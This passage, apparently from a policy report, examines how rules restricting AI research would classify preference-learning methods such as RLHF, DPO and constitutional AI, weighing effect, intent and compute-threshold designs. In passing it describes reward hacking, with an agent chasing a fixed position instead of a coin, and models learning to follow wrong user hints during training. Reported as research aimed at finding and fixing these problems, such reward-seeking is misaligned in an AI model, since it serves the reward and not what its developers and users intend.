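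If others would have built RLHF anyway, OpenAI's researchers deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for whatever the method did for safety. Christiano accepts that part of the value of his work came from doing it sooner, and the same is true of the harm. But a ban that bound every company would have stopped Google's version as well as OpenAI's. Substitutes would have been harder to stop. A company forbidden to use RLHF in 2022 could still have hired people to correct a chatbot's answers, trained it on the corrections and put it on a free web page.

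## How preference-learning research could be classified now

Developers now have alternatives to RLHF that work without human judges, without a separate reward model or, for some tasks, without preferences at all. A rule that covered only InstructGPT's exact training method would therefore miss much of the training AI companies do today.

### How the methods have changed

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method that used AI instead of people to judge the harmlessness of answers. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, asked a language model which of two answers fitted them better, and trained a reward model on its choices. People still judged helpfulness.

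RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, covers the method's later history. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023 drew on the UN's declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. With Claude 3, Anthropic began to train for character traits too, and its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. The principles help generate the training data, so a developer can redirect the training by rewriting a sentence, a change that an inspector who read only the code would not see.

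Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford removed the separate reward model in May 2023 with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which says how likely each answer should become given its reward. Turned round, it gives the reward that a trained model implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

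$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the chosen answer four times as likely as at the start and the rejected one half as likely. The implied difference in reward is $0.1 \times \ln 8 \approx 0.21$, which corresponds to people picking the chosen answer about 55% of the time. If they pick it more often, training further raises its probability relative to the rejected answer's. The code looks like ordinary supervised learning, and an inspector can no longer identify preference learning by looking for one model that scores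 another.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek did without preferences when training its R1 model on mathematics and programming. A program checked the model's answers and rewarded the correct ones. An experimental version trained only in this way improved from about 16% to over 70% on a competition mathematics exam. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences.

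According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of post-training, and companies are rapidly increasing the computing power they use for it. But work on human feedback continues, and some of it promises large gains.

### Five projects under three definitions

This section classifies five projects that a research group might propose today under an effect rule, an intent rule and a list. The effect and intent rules are the sample rules from the beginning of this report. For the list, a regulator could borrow the definition of training methods in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers generating training data as well as training algorithms. The treaty doesn't ban everything in that definition, but the definition is a published list with a stated reason.

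| Project | Effect rule | List rule | Intent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference algorithm that needs fewer human judgments | Probably covered | Covered | Depends on how the researchers describe it |
| Study of reward hacking | Not covered, unless it leads to a fix that improves training | Covered only if it develops a new training method | Exempt |
| Better tools for human judges | Covered if the tools work well | Covered if the judgments become training data | Exempt |
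| Dataset of safety refusals | Not covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Theory of which traits spread in training | Not covered yet | Not covered | Exempt |

The algorithm is the strongest candidate for restriction. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system that matched the results of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 human choices with fewer than 20,000. It updates the reward model and the language model as choices come in, estimates the uncertainty in the reward model's predictions, and selects informative comparisons. The researchers expect a million choices to give the results that ordinary RLHF would get from a billion. If each choice takes a minute, a billion choices would occupy about 8,300 people for a year, at 2,000 hours each, and a million would occupy about eight.

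Even so, the effect rule doesn't clearly cover the algorithm. The rule mentions sharp cuts in computing power, but the algorithm cuts human labour. To be covered, it would have to make general-purpose models significantly more capable, and the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation from a measured saving of about tenfold. A regulator who believes the extrapolation should restrict the work, since companies could then afford far more feedback.

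The regulator can't settle this by asking which algorithm is best, because researchers have no agreed way to find out. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, notes that developers still rely on variants of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, about a decade after its invention. He thinks better algorithms probably exist, but researchers lack consistent statistical methods for comparing them and an accepted way to turn benchmark results into a ranking. He also argues that nobody really cares about scores on Atari games, so a paper that reports them implies that the gains will carry over to some other problem, which it usually doesn't name. Under the effect rule, the regulator has to judge whether those gains will carry over.

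An intent rule might treat two very similar algorithms differently. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gets more out of each comparison by steering the model towards answers whose value is uncertain. The abstract introduces RLHF as a way of aligning language models, so the project could qualify as research on making AI do what people intend. Asghari and colleagues' abstract mentions only efficiency. Their project could therefore fall under the rule while Zhang's does not, though rewriting one sentence of their abstract would remove the difference.

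Better tools for human judges show a sharper conflict between effect and intent. Such a tool might be an AI assistant that points out mistakes in a summary before someone rates it. That is safety research by almost anyone's standards, because training can reward any error the judges miss. But it also makes feedback more informative. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $p$, one comparison carries

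$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which is better. That is about 0.16 bits at 73% accuracy and 0.53 bits at 90%. (The accuracies are invented.) A tool that improved judges by this much would be worth more than three times as many labels. So it would have the same kind of effect as the algorithm, and a consistent effect rule would have to cover both if the gain were large enough.

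The dataset of refusals is a problem only for the list. It teaches a model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, and probably adds nothing to what the model can do. But the borrowed list includes data generation, so it covers the project most obviously meant for safety. A regulator could exempt safety datasets, though that category has no clear edge either. OpenAI, for example, has built a set of realistic conversations for training honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, with situations from health, law and engineering. A model that admits uncertainty and explains its reasoning is both safer and more useful to a lawyer.

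The reward-hacking study looks harmless while it only measures the problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If a developer moved the coin around during training and the agent learned to find it anywhere, the developer would have corrected the agent's goal and also made it more capable. A regulator who approved the original study would have to decide whether to approve the fix.

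### A theory with more than one use

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) states the aim as finding which pressures cause misaligned traits, so that developers can address them. None of the definitions clearly covers this work, but theory can still advance capability.

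Soubki and colleagues derived a closely related result a month earlier, and it shows why. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, its average level changes by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Biologists call the general version the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. A trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded.

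Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. Three quarters of those answers are correct, compared with a quarter of the rest. A training step then makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to

$$0.5 \times (0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8) = 55\%,$$

although the reward depends only on being correct.

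Soubki and colleagues saw this in a small language model they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. When at least half the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The formula closely tracked the change.

It would work equally well for a trait that a company wants, such as checking one's own calculations. Other explanatory research has the same potential. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a finding that one small component of the changes to a model's parameters accounts for almost all its gains in reasoning and develops linearly. An engineer might use that to predict the result of a training run from its early stages and skip part of the rest. Nobody has shown that van der Weij's framework offers a comparable saving, so an effect rule shouldn't cover it yet.

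The evidence of intent is unusually good because it predates the paper. Seven months earlier, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the organisation would study whether future models will have misaligned preferences and whether training against them will fail. An inspector can trust such a plan more than an introduction written afterwards. But the paper also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and a note states that the broader research agenda is Apollo's and not necessarily theirs. A regulator that classified research by purpose would need to know whose purpose counts.

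Even a safety finding can be awkward for developers to act on. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A cautious company could respond by narrowing its training, but varied training also helps a model handle many kinds of work.

### Combined designs

A regulator can combine definitions. The table applies several combinations to RLHF, using what the imagined regulator knew at each decision date.

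| Design | June 2017 | September 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect test, with published lists of restricted and exempt work | Not covered | Disputed | Covered, unless an old exemption still applies |
| Controlled and Banned classes | Probably unrestricted | Controlled, if restricted at all | Controlled or Banned |
| Review when a method moves to general-purpose models | Review once work on language models begins | Review of the move beyond summaries | Further review before wider use |
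| Review of publication only | Research continues; the regulator may delay papers | Research continues; the basic method is already public | Research continues; the basic method is already public |
| Threshold of $10^{22}$ operations per run | Not noticed | Not noticed | Not noticed |

Published lists make an effect test more predictable, because researchers would check them first and the regulator would forecast effects only for projects on neither list. The risk with RLHF is an overly generous exemption. In 2017, a regulator could reasonably have exempted "learning goals from human feedback", which was cheap and came from people worried about safety. A permanent exemption would still have applied to InstructGPT. If exemptions expired after two years, this one would have needed renewal in June 2019 and again in June 2021. By the second renewal, the regulator would have known about the summarization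 work and about OpenAI's sales of access to GPT-3.

Under the draft treaty, the Research Controls division must instead decide whether each restricted research activity is Controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or Banned, meaning they prohibit it. The ban also applies to anyone who funds, hosts or supervises the research or supplies chips for it.

Under Controlled status, OpenAI's researchers could have continued their work while the regulator monitored it. The regulator might have learned before March 2022 that customers liked the results and that labellers could prefer a small model's outputs to GPT-3's. A ban would have forced the same team to stop, along with anyone using RLHF to study how human feedback goes wrong.

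The draft doesn't say how officials should choose between the classes, and Article VIII exempts specific applications but not alignment research in general. A separate provision lets officials exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but that doesn't help a researcher whose new alignment method also makes models much more capable. The Controlled class is the obvious place for such work, and the draft would be safer for alignment researchers if it said so.

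A regulator could also leave a method alone until researchers apply it to general-purpose models. This rule fits RLHF's history well, because the work on robots and Atari games would have needed no approval. The first review might have come very early, though, since Christiano and Radford tried a language-model prototype in mid-2017. The results were poor, so a reviewer would have had little reason to stop them. If that had been the only review, it would have been wasted. The regulator would have needed to review the work again when the team moved to GPT-2, and again when it went from summaries to instructions of every kind.

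Most work on preference learning now starts with language models, so this trigger would do little to distinguish one project from another. A better trigger would be a company's decision to use a method in its leading model or a product. Small experiments would stay unrestricted, and the reviewer could compare the model before and after training, but other companies may already know the method by then.

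That drawback is the reason for treating publication separately. A publication rule slows the spread of a method much more than its first use. If a regulator had let OpenAI do the research but not publish it, Meta's team could not have relied on OpenAI's papers when it built its own RLHF chatbot in 2023. But OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT, with a longer lead over its rivals, and academics would have found it harder to study RLHF's failures.

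Governments have tried such rules before. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. Until 1996, the United States also treated some cryptography as a military export. The cryptography controls are the less encouraging precedent for AI, because cryptography, like preference learning, had many legitimate uses and protected people.

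### Would a compute threshold have noticed InstructGPT?

InstructGPT would probably have fallen below the draft treaty's computing limits, though that depends on how inspectors count operations. The largest RLHF run used about $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which is 52% of the level at which monitoring begins and about 5% of the separate limit for post-training.

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than the draft's overall maximum of $10^{24}$ operations, and many were free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications, which is what the post-training limit is meant to do. RLHF changed GPT-3 enough for customers to treat it as a different product, but the modification was tiny when measured in operations.

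It would also have been easy to hide. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could perform $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days. At that speed, InstructGPT's RLHF would have taken

$$0.52 \times 7.3 \approx 3.8 \text{ days},$$

leaving aside the problem of fitting so large a model into the chips' memory.

Two other ways of counting would have changed the result. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches in which developers train with many different settings. If inspectors had added such runs together, two attempts at full size would have crossed the monitoring threshold. They could also have counted RLHF together with GPT-3's original training, for a total of about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 32 times the threshold. But that rule would also cover every adjustment to a large model, including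 a few hours of training on refusals.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped catch the early research. One Atari run in 2017 cost about $25 in computing. The recent work on traits also uses little compute. Each of Soubki and colleagues' runs on arithmetic used 12,800 answers from a model with half a billion parameters. If a question and its answer come to 150 tokens, that is roughly $10^{16}$ operations, a millionth of the threshold. A regulator can use a compute limit to detect that a company is using a method on a large scale, but not to identify the small experiment that produced the method.

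### Missed methods and blocked safety work

Any review will flag some harmless projects and miss some important ones. Suppose that in a hypothetical year researchers propose 100 preference-learning projects, five of which would speed up AI as much as critics think RLHF did. Reviewers flag four of those five, but also 19 of the other 95. Only four of the 23 flagged projects, or 17%, are ones the regulator wanted to find.

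If flagged projects are banned, safety researchers and others lose 19 harmless projects so that the regulator can stop four important ones. If flagged projects instead wait three months for a review, the harmless ones lose a total of less than five years of work. The four important ones also go ahead after the review, unless it finds a reason to stop them. PPO's long use suggests that few of the many algorithms that promise improvements are important, which makes false alarms more likely and an automatic ban harder to justify.

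For the five projects above, a sensible rule would exempt the work on refusals, the theory and the measurement of reward hacking. The teams behind the algorithm and the judging tools would register their plans, and reviewers would assess either method before a company used it in a leading model. Applied to RLHF, this rule would have allowed the 2017 experiments without review but required one for InstructGPT. The reviewers might well have approved it, because the model made up less information and pleased its users, and the researchers' papers contained no warning about a commercial race.

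Opponents of any restriction on research can reply that registration is already too much. Under the draft treaty, officials could send interviewers and auditors and monitor where researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect outside AI, but expect them to be somewhat broad within it. Alignment researchers work within AI, so they could not count on being unaffected.

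Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but answer that without an agreement, a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a serious reply from anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It justifies some surveillance of the most powerful projects, but it doesn't show that inspectors need to watch someone writing examples of polite refusals.

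Another objection is that society should build defences and adapt, as it does with most dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, are cheap to carry out and very hard to defend against. But preference learning is one of the defences, since companies use it to make models refuse to help with such attacks. Restricting it therefore has a larger downside than restricting a method that only makes models cheaper to train.

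The treaty's supporters have their own reason to classify research carefully. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt could end once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve. If the research rules stop those researchers from testing new methods, the halt will last longer, and governments will have more time to tire of it.
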